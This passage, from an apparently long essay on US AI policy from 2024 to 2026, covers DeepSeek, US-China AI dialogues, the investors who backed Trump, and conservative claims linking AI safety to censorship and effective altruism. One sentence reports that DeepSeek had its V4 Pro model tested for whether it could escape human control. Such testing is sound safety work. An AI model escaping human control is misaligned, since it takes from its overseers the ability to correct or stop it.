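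On 27 January David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. He argued that the order had hobbled American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own, which he said it obviously would not.

The argument is weak on both points. EO 14110 required companies to report on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of training tokens. For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, so an American laboratory could have built the same model without filing that report. China also regulated its companies. Siddiqui and colleagues cite research that contrasts American prohibitions with China's licensing of certain AI systems, and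 China had required security assessments for public chatbots since August 2023. The Chinese rules were largely about political content and were not equivalent to Biden's order, but DeepSeek's success was not due to an absence of regulation.

Supporters and opponents of chip controls also drew opposite lessons from R1. The Internet Governance Project argued that the controls were making Chinese companies more competitive, not less. Those who wanted tighter controls could point out that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip for the Chinese market by slowing its connections to other chips below the 2022 limit while leaving most of its processing power intact, and Washington did not ban it until October 2023. On this view, R1 was evidence against the first version of the rules, not against the idea of controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained in 2024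 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That supports the case for controls, although the ban could also have made his engineers more inventive.

DeepSeek probably did affect later wording. In January 2025 Trump blamed the threat to American leadership on Biden's policies and on ideological bias. In July the White House opened its Action Plan by describing a race for global dominance. It called for leading American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and told government testers to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. All of this would make sense as a response to R1, but the atmosphere had been changing gradually, and DeepSeek was a memorable event that people could associate with the change. The Manhattan Project proposal predates R1, and Kraus found that American searches for "AI race" had risen soon after the release of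 ChatGPT in late 2022. He concludes that Trump inherited an atmosphere with stronger incentives to innovate at any cost.

### Negotiating with a rival

Biden had also negotiated with China. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, and that November Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the commission had recommended in 2021. The two countries agreed on more than the talk of a race suggested. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from both governments and companies, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of AI risk except privacy. They relied on their own judgement and did not measure how consistently different readers would code the same passages. They also collected the documents in April 2024, before the change of president.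 Even so, both governments had expressed similar worries in documents written for domestic audiences.

The official safety talks then stopped for two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that they signed nothing.

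Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led much of the American effort. In May he said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. The United States would apply its own best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world", he told CNBC, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent thought the American lead made negotiation possible, which is close to the Biden team's view that leadership and safeguards go together.

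It is also a reason for China to be wary. Thorbecke reported that before the next summit, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She proposed a modest goal, that each side learn enough about what the other feared and how it was managing the danger to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that they should be careful about what they share, because in its model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities take more risks. Exchanging test methods and accident reports is safer in that respect than showing a rival exactly how far behind it is.

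Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they described the agreement differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In China's official list of eight outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the seventh item is a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

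Berkowitz noted that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, a teletype link that the two governments agreed to set up in 1963. That link did not require either government to build fewer missiles, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. An incident channel likewise does not require either country to slow AI development. Trump said at the same summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed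 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The American aims had grown by November. In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. The Straits Times also quotes him on the need to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", language that Biden's officials could have used. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

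Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards Trump told reporters that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. China's account had a single line on the subject, about strengthening communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

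Bessent gave the most specific version, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke called this the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. The agreement he described covers more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, since most military operations are not nuclear. But in 2024 both governments included the commitment in their published accounts, while the line Thorbecke quotes from China's account this time does not mention military operations. Without an agreed text, nobody can tell what counts as "major" or whether a human who approves a machine's list of targets has taken part in the decision.

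Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between the two positions, and there need not be one, because rivals can agree not to let machines start a war while still competing to build better ones. Rivals find it harder to agree on anything that would slow the leader, such as a wait before release, and no account of the 2026 talks includes such a promise.

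A promise like that would depend on what each side believes the other would do. In 2025 Sacks took it as obvious that China would not restrain its companies, a claim of the kind Thorbecke calls America's favourite "but-China" argument. The record she reports partly supports it. Of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report from the developer. In the autumn of 2026, however, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for severe risks, DeepSeek hired an outside assessor to examine whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Chinese officials also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. A few months of better conduct cannot show that China would match an American slowdown, but American officials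 can no longer simply assume that it would refuse.

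## The 2024 campaign and the technology investors who backed Trump

Trump first promised to repeal Biden's AI order on 2 December 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed it, and his complaint was about censorship, not innovation or China. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he said that on his first day back in office he would cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to turning AI against Americans for their political speech, The Post Millennial reported.

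Several wealthy technology investors later campaigned against the order, but their support for Trump became public only in the summer of 2024, half a year after he had promised to repeal it. If they influenced his policy, they did so through the reasons he gave for repeal and the people he chose to carry it out.

### The platform and the draft order

On 8 July, the Republican Party (2024) put in its platform the promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it also accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the order's place, Republicans would support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". That is the whole section on AI, which comes in the chapter on the economy, between a promise to end the "Crypto crackdown" and plans for space. The party promised to make America "dominant" in energy but made no such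 promise about AI.

Innovation was now a reason for repeal alongside censorship, and both reasons reappeared in EO 14179, along with the phrase "human flourishing". Trump never said during the campaign what that phrase meant. The Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) notes that he did not explain it in his acceptance speech, and suggests the Vatican and the Chicago School of economics as possible sources. Both Catholics and free-market economists could support the phrase, which is useful in a party platform.

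"Radical Leftwing ideas" was also unclear, but probably referred to Biden's measures on discrimination. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 agencies had used his order to write safeguards for AI in decisions about government benefits, and a rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. Other critics objected to Biden's use of an executive order to make AI policy, though Trump later made most of his own AI policy the same way. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree, according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

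People close to Trump were meanwhile drafting a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes a draft with a section called "Make America First in AI". The draft proposed a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. These allies therefore still wanted models to be tested, but disagreed with Biden about who should do it.

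The draft shows what some of Trump's allies wanted, but does not establish that he had agreed to it. An unnamed source said that staff of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute denied that the text was its official position, and the campaign said that only Trump or his authorised staff could announce policy. Six months later, Trump signed EO 14179, which ordered a review of Biden's measures but did not include the draft's military projects or industry-led agencies.

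### What the investors objected to

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, with Ben Horowitz. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and make money when a few of them become very valuable. Andreessen had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

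Two weeks before Biden signed EO 14110, Andreessen (2023) argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down was immoral. He wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from disease to car crashes, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and preventing such an AI from existing was "a form of murder". He also claimed that a campaign against technology had run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

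Andreessen counts the deaths that delaying AI might cause but not those from rushing it. Drug regulators have to weigh both, since a slow approval and a dangerous medicine can each kill people. Andreessen's business practice was also more cautious than his manifesto. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) points out that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed many people in trust and safety, and that his firm had a written code of ethics.

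By the following summer, Andreessen was making a more political argument. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published three days before the Republican platform, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, which they called "Little Tech". They accused large companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules for their own benefit.

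Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year to follow. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but half the budget of a startup with $10 million to spend. The large company might even welcome the rule, because it keeps competitors out.

Andreessen and Horowitz had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen warned Biden's order would create an "OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil producers' cartel. But the order required companies to file reports, not to obtain licences, and the reporting duty applied to models far larger than most startups could afford to train. Andreessen's objection makes more sense as a prediction of what would follow the order than as a description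 of the order itself.

California's SB 1047 was closer to what he feared. The bill, from a Democratic state senator, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Few startups would have met the threshold, but opponents argued that startups often build on free models from larger companies, which might stop releasing them for fear of lawsuits.

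Martin Casado, an a16z partner, campaigned against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), he later said that an investor with an obvious bias should not drive such a debate, but that "in that case I was actually driving the conversation". Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024, and leading Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed it, so the dispute is weak evidence for why investors preferred Trump.

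AI was also only one of six complaints in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Another was a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. Biden wanted people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% tax on their income, including these gains. If a founder's shares rose by $200 million on paper after a funding round, a 25% tax on the gain would be $50 million, due in cash even though the shares are hard to sell. Andreessen predicted that this would end venture capital. But the Treasury's proposal already let people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets postpone the tax on those assets until they sold them, for an extra charge.

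Cryptocurrency also mattered a great deal. a16z had invested heavily in it, and Biden's securities regulator was suing crypto companies for breaking rules they considered unclear. Horowitz called this an "un-American crypto crackdown", and he and Andreessen described crypto as an "emotional" election issue, according to Quartz. Hetzner notes that they did not mention the collapse of FTX, a fraudulent crypto exchange, which had given regulators good reason to look harder at the industry.

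Andreessen and Horowitz wanted to protect startups from large companies, but they also objected when regulators stopped large companies from buying startups. These positions are consistent for a venture capitalist, because selling a startup to Google or Microsoft is one of the main ways to make money, but such sales do less for competition. *Project 2025 and RNC platform* (2024), a memo from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, quotes a report that the Republican platform did not mention antitrust enforcement against those companies.

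### Andreessen's meetings in Washington

The most widely repeated story about Biden and AI comes from Andreessen. He and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, where they could not see Biden but met what Andreessen called "very senior people in the White House" (quoted by Mind Matters). On a podcast that July, they said they had met officials including Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

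Andreessen gave the first version of the story on the same podcast. He said he had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, might require banning kinds of mathematics. By his account, they answered that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He said he was quoting their reply "verbatim".

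After the election, in December 2024, Marc Andreessen gave a broader account to the journalist Bari Weiss. He said that under Biden's policy AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring group. He said the government would work with a handful of large companies and control them closely. He found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", and TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) describes them as a key reason for his endorsement of Trump. In July, however, he had called the tax on unrealised gains "the final straw".

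TechCrunch noted at the time that it was not known how the officials remembered the conversations. Altman, whose company would obviously have benefited from such a plan, gave the clearest denial. TechCrunch later reported that he disputed Andreessen's description.

The Biden administration's published policy does not match the story either. EO 14110 directed agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Startups depend on these models, so a government that wanted to abolish AI startups would have had good reason to restrict them. Someone may well have said something like what Andreessen describes, since officials can be blunter in private than in print, and the nuclear comparison has a basis in Congress's 1946 decision to make information about atomic weapons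 secret. But a remark in a meeting would not show that the administration had adopted such a policy, and Andreessen remains the main source for both the remark and what it meant.

### Money and appointments

Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump, according to public records reported by The Free Press. A super PAC is a political committee that can accept donations of any size. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, gave over $250 million in disclosed contributions, mostly to America PAC, which he had founded to help elect Trump.

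*Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported in July that Horowitz also planned a significant donation to Trump's campaign. That October, after Biden had withdrawn and Vice President Kamala Harris had become the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would donate to groups supporting Harris, an old friend.

David Sacks helped bring other donors to Trump. He had been an early PayPal executive, alongside Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. He later founded a software company, which Microsoft bought, and a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He became widely known as a host of the *All-In* podcast. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million. On the podcast that month, Trump said that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him the country needed more energy for AI to compete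 with China, according to The Washington Post.

Several people from this world then took government posts.

| Person | Background | Position under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Venture capitalist; worked for Thiel and co-founded Narya Capital | Vice president |
| David Sacks | PayPal executive; founder of Craft Ventures | White House adviser on AI and crypto |
| Michael Kratsios | Worked for Thiel; technology official in Trump's first term; executive at Scale AI | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy |
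| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at a16z | White House policy adviser on AI |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at a16z | Head of the federal personnel office; co-chair of the AI task force from October 2026 |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of a16z | Member of the president's council of science advisers |

The appointments are better evidence of influence than the donations. Sacks and Kratsios were two of the three officials who led the review of Biden's measures under EO 14179. But Kratsios had also worked for Trump in 2019, when the stated aim was still "leadership", so his return does not explain the change to "dominance". Hetzner describes Vance as a critic of the largest technology companies, a position that pleased some startup founders, so he was not simply a spokesman for the industry.

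Technology investors were divided between the candidates. Hundreds signed a pledge called "VCs for Kamala", and Harris's supporters included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, and Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's early investors. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, gave more than $10 million to help her. These men supported Harris even though their financial interests were much like Andreessen's.

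### How much AI mattered

AI was a grievance for Andreessen and Horowitz, but probably not the decisive one. Their firm, a16z, had put nearly $50 million into political committees by July 2024, mostly into Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, according to *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). Fairshake concentrated on Congress and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat, in her Senate primary, more than twice Andreessen's recorded donations to elect Trump. The comparison is imperfect because Fairshake also pooled money from other companies, including Coinbase and Ripple. But a16z sent most of its political money there, which suggests that crypto was its first priority.

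Musk, the largest donor at $250 million, did not share their view of AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In August 2024, weeks after he endorsed Trump, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047. UnHerd quotes his later estimate that AI has a "10-20% chance of killing everyone". Ending AI safety rules is therefore unlikely to have been his reason for donating.

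Trump was more worried about AI than the platform implied. In a February 2024 television interview he called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". According to Sherwood News, Horowitz recalled that over dinner that summer Trump had described AI as "very scary", but said that "we absolutely have to win" because otherwise China would. Horowitz was campaigning for Trump, and his recollection may be selective. Still, the account fits Trump's other remarks, and it contains his administration's later argument that the danger of AI was a reason to develop it first.

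Andreessen already knew that raising China helped his case in Washington. In 2023 he said that he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" there and that they would "go very differently" depending on whether China came up (Mollman, 2023). *The Little Tech Agenda* tied startups to "American technology supremacy", a phrase close in meaning to "dominance". Investors therefore probably helped to move the case against Biden's order from free speech towards national strength. Officials of both parties had also used such language for years, and Trump himself was fond of the word "dominance".

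### The alliance in office

In office, Sacks used the Little Tech argument against Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for those who wanted AI to move faster. A company can gain from a rule and also be right about the danger, so a commercial motive does not settle whether the rule is needed. If such a motive discredited an argument, it would also discredit the accusers', because a16z had invested in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. In March 2026 Sacks recirculated Andreessen's December 2024 interview, adding that some officials responsible for Biden's policy now worked for Anthropic.

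The first open opposition came from Trump's populist supporters, many of whom distrusted Silicon Valley. When Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, some of them sent the White House two alternative drafts, according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). They and some Republican governors thought the planned order would favor AI companies and weaken states' rights.

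The government then split over frontier models. In May 2026 the White House prepared an order that would ask companies to submit advanced models for federal review (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*). Trump withdrew it on 21 May, according to Axios (2026), and signed EO 14409 twelve days later. By early July OpenAI was holding back its GPT-5.6 model while it talked daily with officials about the release, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Biden's order had not given the government a way to delay a release.

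Techdirt concluded that the investors had wanted access and power all along, citing how long they spent on their 2024 podcast complaining that Biden would not see them. They did complain about that, but they may also have sincerely opposed Biden's policies. The events of 2026 better support the view that they misjudged Trump. They had helped elect a president who found AI frightening, and once a model looked dangerous enough, his officials intervened in ways that Andreessen had accused Biden of planning.

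The investors' allies still had a voice in October 2026, when Trump's new AI task force began work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sacks remained wary of anything that might slow development, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight. Kupor, the former a16z partner who now co-chaired the task force, argued that fixed legislation would soon be out of date. He preferred outside audits reported to company boards, because directors who ignored a warning could face consequences under securities law. His proposal would leave much of the checking to the private sector, as the "industry-led" agencies in the 2024 draft would have done.

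## Why many conservatives tied AI safety to censorship and effective altruism

When Trump first promised to repeal EO 14110, in December 2023, he complained that the government was using AI to censor Americans. Less than two years later, David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear of AI to get rules that suited it. Republicans often ran these complaints together, but they concern different people. The censorship charge is that officials and activists on the left use "safety" as a pretext for policing opinion. The other charge concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Critics of EA say that its donors paid to turn Washington's attention to the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and that large AI companies gain from the resulting rules.

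### From social media to AI

The censorship charge began with social media. In 2021, Biden administration officials pressed Facebook, YouTube and Amazon to restrict posts, videos and books, many of them about COVID-19 vaccines. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) says all three companies changed their moderation policies in response by the end of 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed in August 2024 that officials had pressured the company.

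Whether they broke the law is unsettled. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the states and individuals suing the government lacked standing, because they had not shown that official pressure probably caused the restrictions they complained of. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further than the ruling in a letter the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), which presented a dissent's phrase, "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", as fact. The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, also went further than the ruling when it told the committee that the Court had "rejected" the claims of unconstitutional pressure.

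In a September 2024 letter to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, Cruz applied the argument to AI. He wrote that EO 14110 would let the government determine "what content Americans can see and share", and that Biden was citing the same vague harms he had used to justify pressure on social media. Chatbots give more reason to worry than social networks in one respect, because a chatbot can decline to write what a network would remove only after somebody had written it, and the user may never learn why. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free speech group, had raised a similar concern with a House subcommittee that February, warning in *Written Testimony of Greg Lukianoff* (2024) that panic about AI could let a few people decide what everyone else may say or ask, in the name of "safety" or "alignment".

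Google provided an example two weeks after that hearing, when users who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew Black and Native American founding fathers. On 22 February Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable".

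The episode showed that a company could build a social aim into a model without telling users, and that the model could get history wrong as a result. Trump used it as an example in his July 2025 order against "woke AI". But no evidence has emerged that any official asked Google to build in that aim. The episode also came almost three months after Trump promised to repeal Biden's order, so it cannot have prompted that promise.

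### What the order and the institute did about speech

*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, written by Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee and published in autumn 2025, makes the most detailed case that the government was involved. It quotes guidance on generative AI that NIST wrote under Biden's EO 14110. The guidance lists hateful content, harmful bias and threats to "information integrity" among the risks that developers should manage. The report also objects to the order's definition of red-teaming. The term usually means attacking a system to find its security holes, but the order also included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

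Those passages are real, and an official could interpret words such as "harmful" very broadly. But NIST's guidance lists twelve risks, starting with help in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and companies were free to ignore it. Cruz's staff answered that it was more than guidance, because NIST had set up a testing programme and turned to companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House. They did not identify any answer that a company changed as a result. They conceded that Biden's officials had "stopped short of fully implementing" their AI plans at the Department of Homeland Security, but wrote that a censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time". Nobody can check that forecast, because Trump's election ended the Biden administration's plans.

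EO 14110 did not require any company to remove or reword content. Developers of the largest models had to report the results of their safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance, the order listed what those tests should cover, which did not include discrimination: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Elsewhere in the order, Biden asked for ways to label AI-generated content and told agencies to enforce existing civil rights law, for example when landlords use AI to screen tenants. Labels affect speech, though they add information to it. The civil rights measures mostly concerned access to housing and jobs.

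The AI Safety Institute had even less to do with opinion. The tests it published in late 2024 measured models' skill at biology, hacking and programming. In March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom was still looking for evidence. Its *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* (2025) announced a request for records that might show whether the institute had suppressed speech.

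The censorship charge is strongest as a warning about what vague language might have allowed. It also helps explain why "safety" disappeared from federal documents while "security" survived. A Republican who associated safety with content moderation could drop the word and still want models tested for whether they could help with cyberattacks. But MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025), which lists EO 14110 among 57 "censorship initiatives", criticizes Trump for rebranding the institute instead of dismantling it.

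### Why "safety" covered both bias and catastrophe

Kraus concedes that "AI safety" sometimes referred to misinformation, diversity and climate change. But concerns about biased systems and catastrophic ones developed separately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes an early safety movement worried about severe harm from future systems and members of Parliament worried about unfair treatment by existing ones. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence.

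AI companies had a practical reason to deal with dangerous and offensive output together. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to produce answers that score well under a set of written rules. Those rules can penalize both nerve gas recipes and racial slurs, so the same staff can use the same method to address both.

Biden's administration had a political reason to define "safety" broadly. Its supporters included civil rights groups as well as people worried about bioweapons, and a broad definition offered something to both. Kamala Harris argued openly for the broad definition in London in November 2023, saying that a faulty algorithm that costs an elderly man his health coverage is an existential threat to him. UnHerd called it "bewildering" that she described bias and misinformation as existential threats. In his letter to RAND, Cruz quoted her remarks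 about disinformation from the same trip as evidence of what the administration meant by safety.

The researchers were often hostile to each other. Deborah Raji, who studies the harms of existing AI at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". They feared that Congress would neglect bias and misinformation, subjects that Cruz considered a cover for censorship.

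Cruz nevertheless treated everyone involved as part of one campaign. In July 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described companies and officials uniting to save the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". That November he asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, as a possible unregistered foreign agent. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes him as saying that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". His evidence was that it lists unemployment and inequality as risks. Ritchie and his co-authors, who work at the centre, ask for updated discrimination law, but their first proposal is a regulator for the most advanced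 AI development.

### Do language models lean left?

Conservatives also suspected that AI systems themselves were biased against them, and most of the published measurements support this. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. Most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, scored close to the centre. This might mean that the later training causes the lean, but the base models answered so incoherently that Rozado called the result inconclusive.

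Questionnaires are a crude way to measure a chatbot's politics. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, and found that models gave different answers when the researchers let them respond freely or reworded the instructions. People rarely ask a chatbot to tick a box, so its score on such a test may be a poor guide to what users see.

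Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in 2025 by asking people to judge ordinary answers. About 10,000 Americans made some 180,000 assessments of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the new answers as less slanted. But an answer that people see as slanted may still be accurate, since the facts can please one party more than the other.

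Companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic was under particular pressure to do so because it had assured the Trump administration in October 2025 that its AI was not "woke", as 404 Media put it. A month later it released a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were requests for help with the same topic, one from a left-wing point of view and one from a right-wing point of view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. These results should be read with caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, and companies have since replaced all of these models.

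The lean could come from the text models learn from, the people who rate their answers or the rules companies write, but none of this research traces it to federal policy. Rozado also found that a modest amount of extra training on partisan text could move a model to the left or the right, so developers can change the lean.

### Effective altruism and its money

The charge against EA reached a wide audience through journalism, and most of the critics quoted were not conservatives. On 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed EO 14110, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation's grants paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think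 tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute. Senator Martin Heinrich and two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow while they were leading work on AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader.

Politico's figures show how much the foundation had given.

| Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
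| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 |

The personal ties were close as well. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jason Matheny had founded CSET, worked on technology in Biden's White House and then become head of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

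Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while adding that it valued ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he transferred his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

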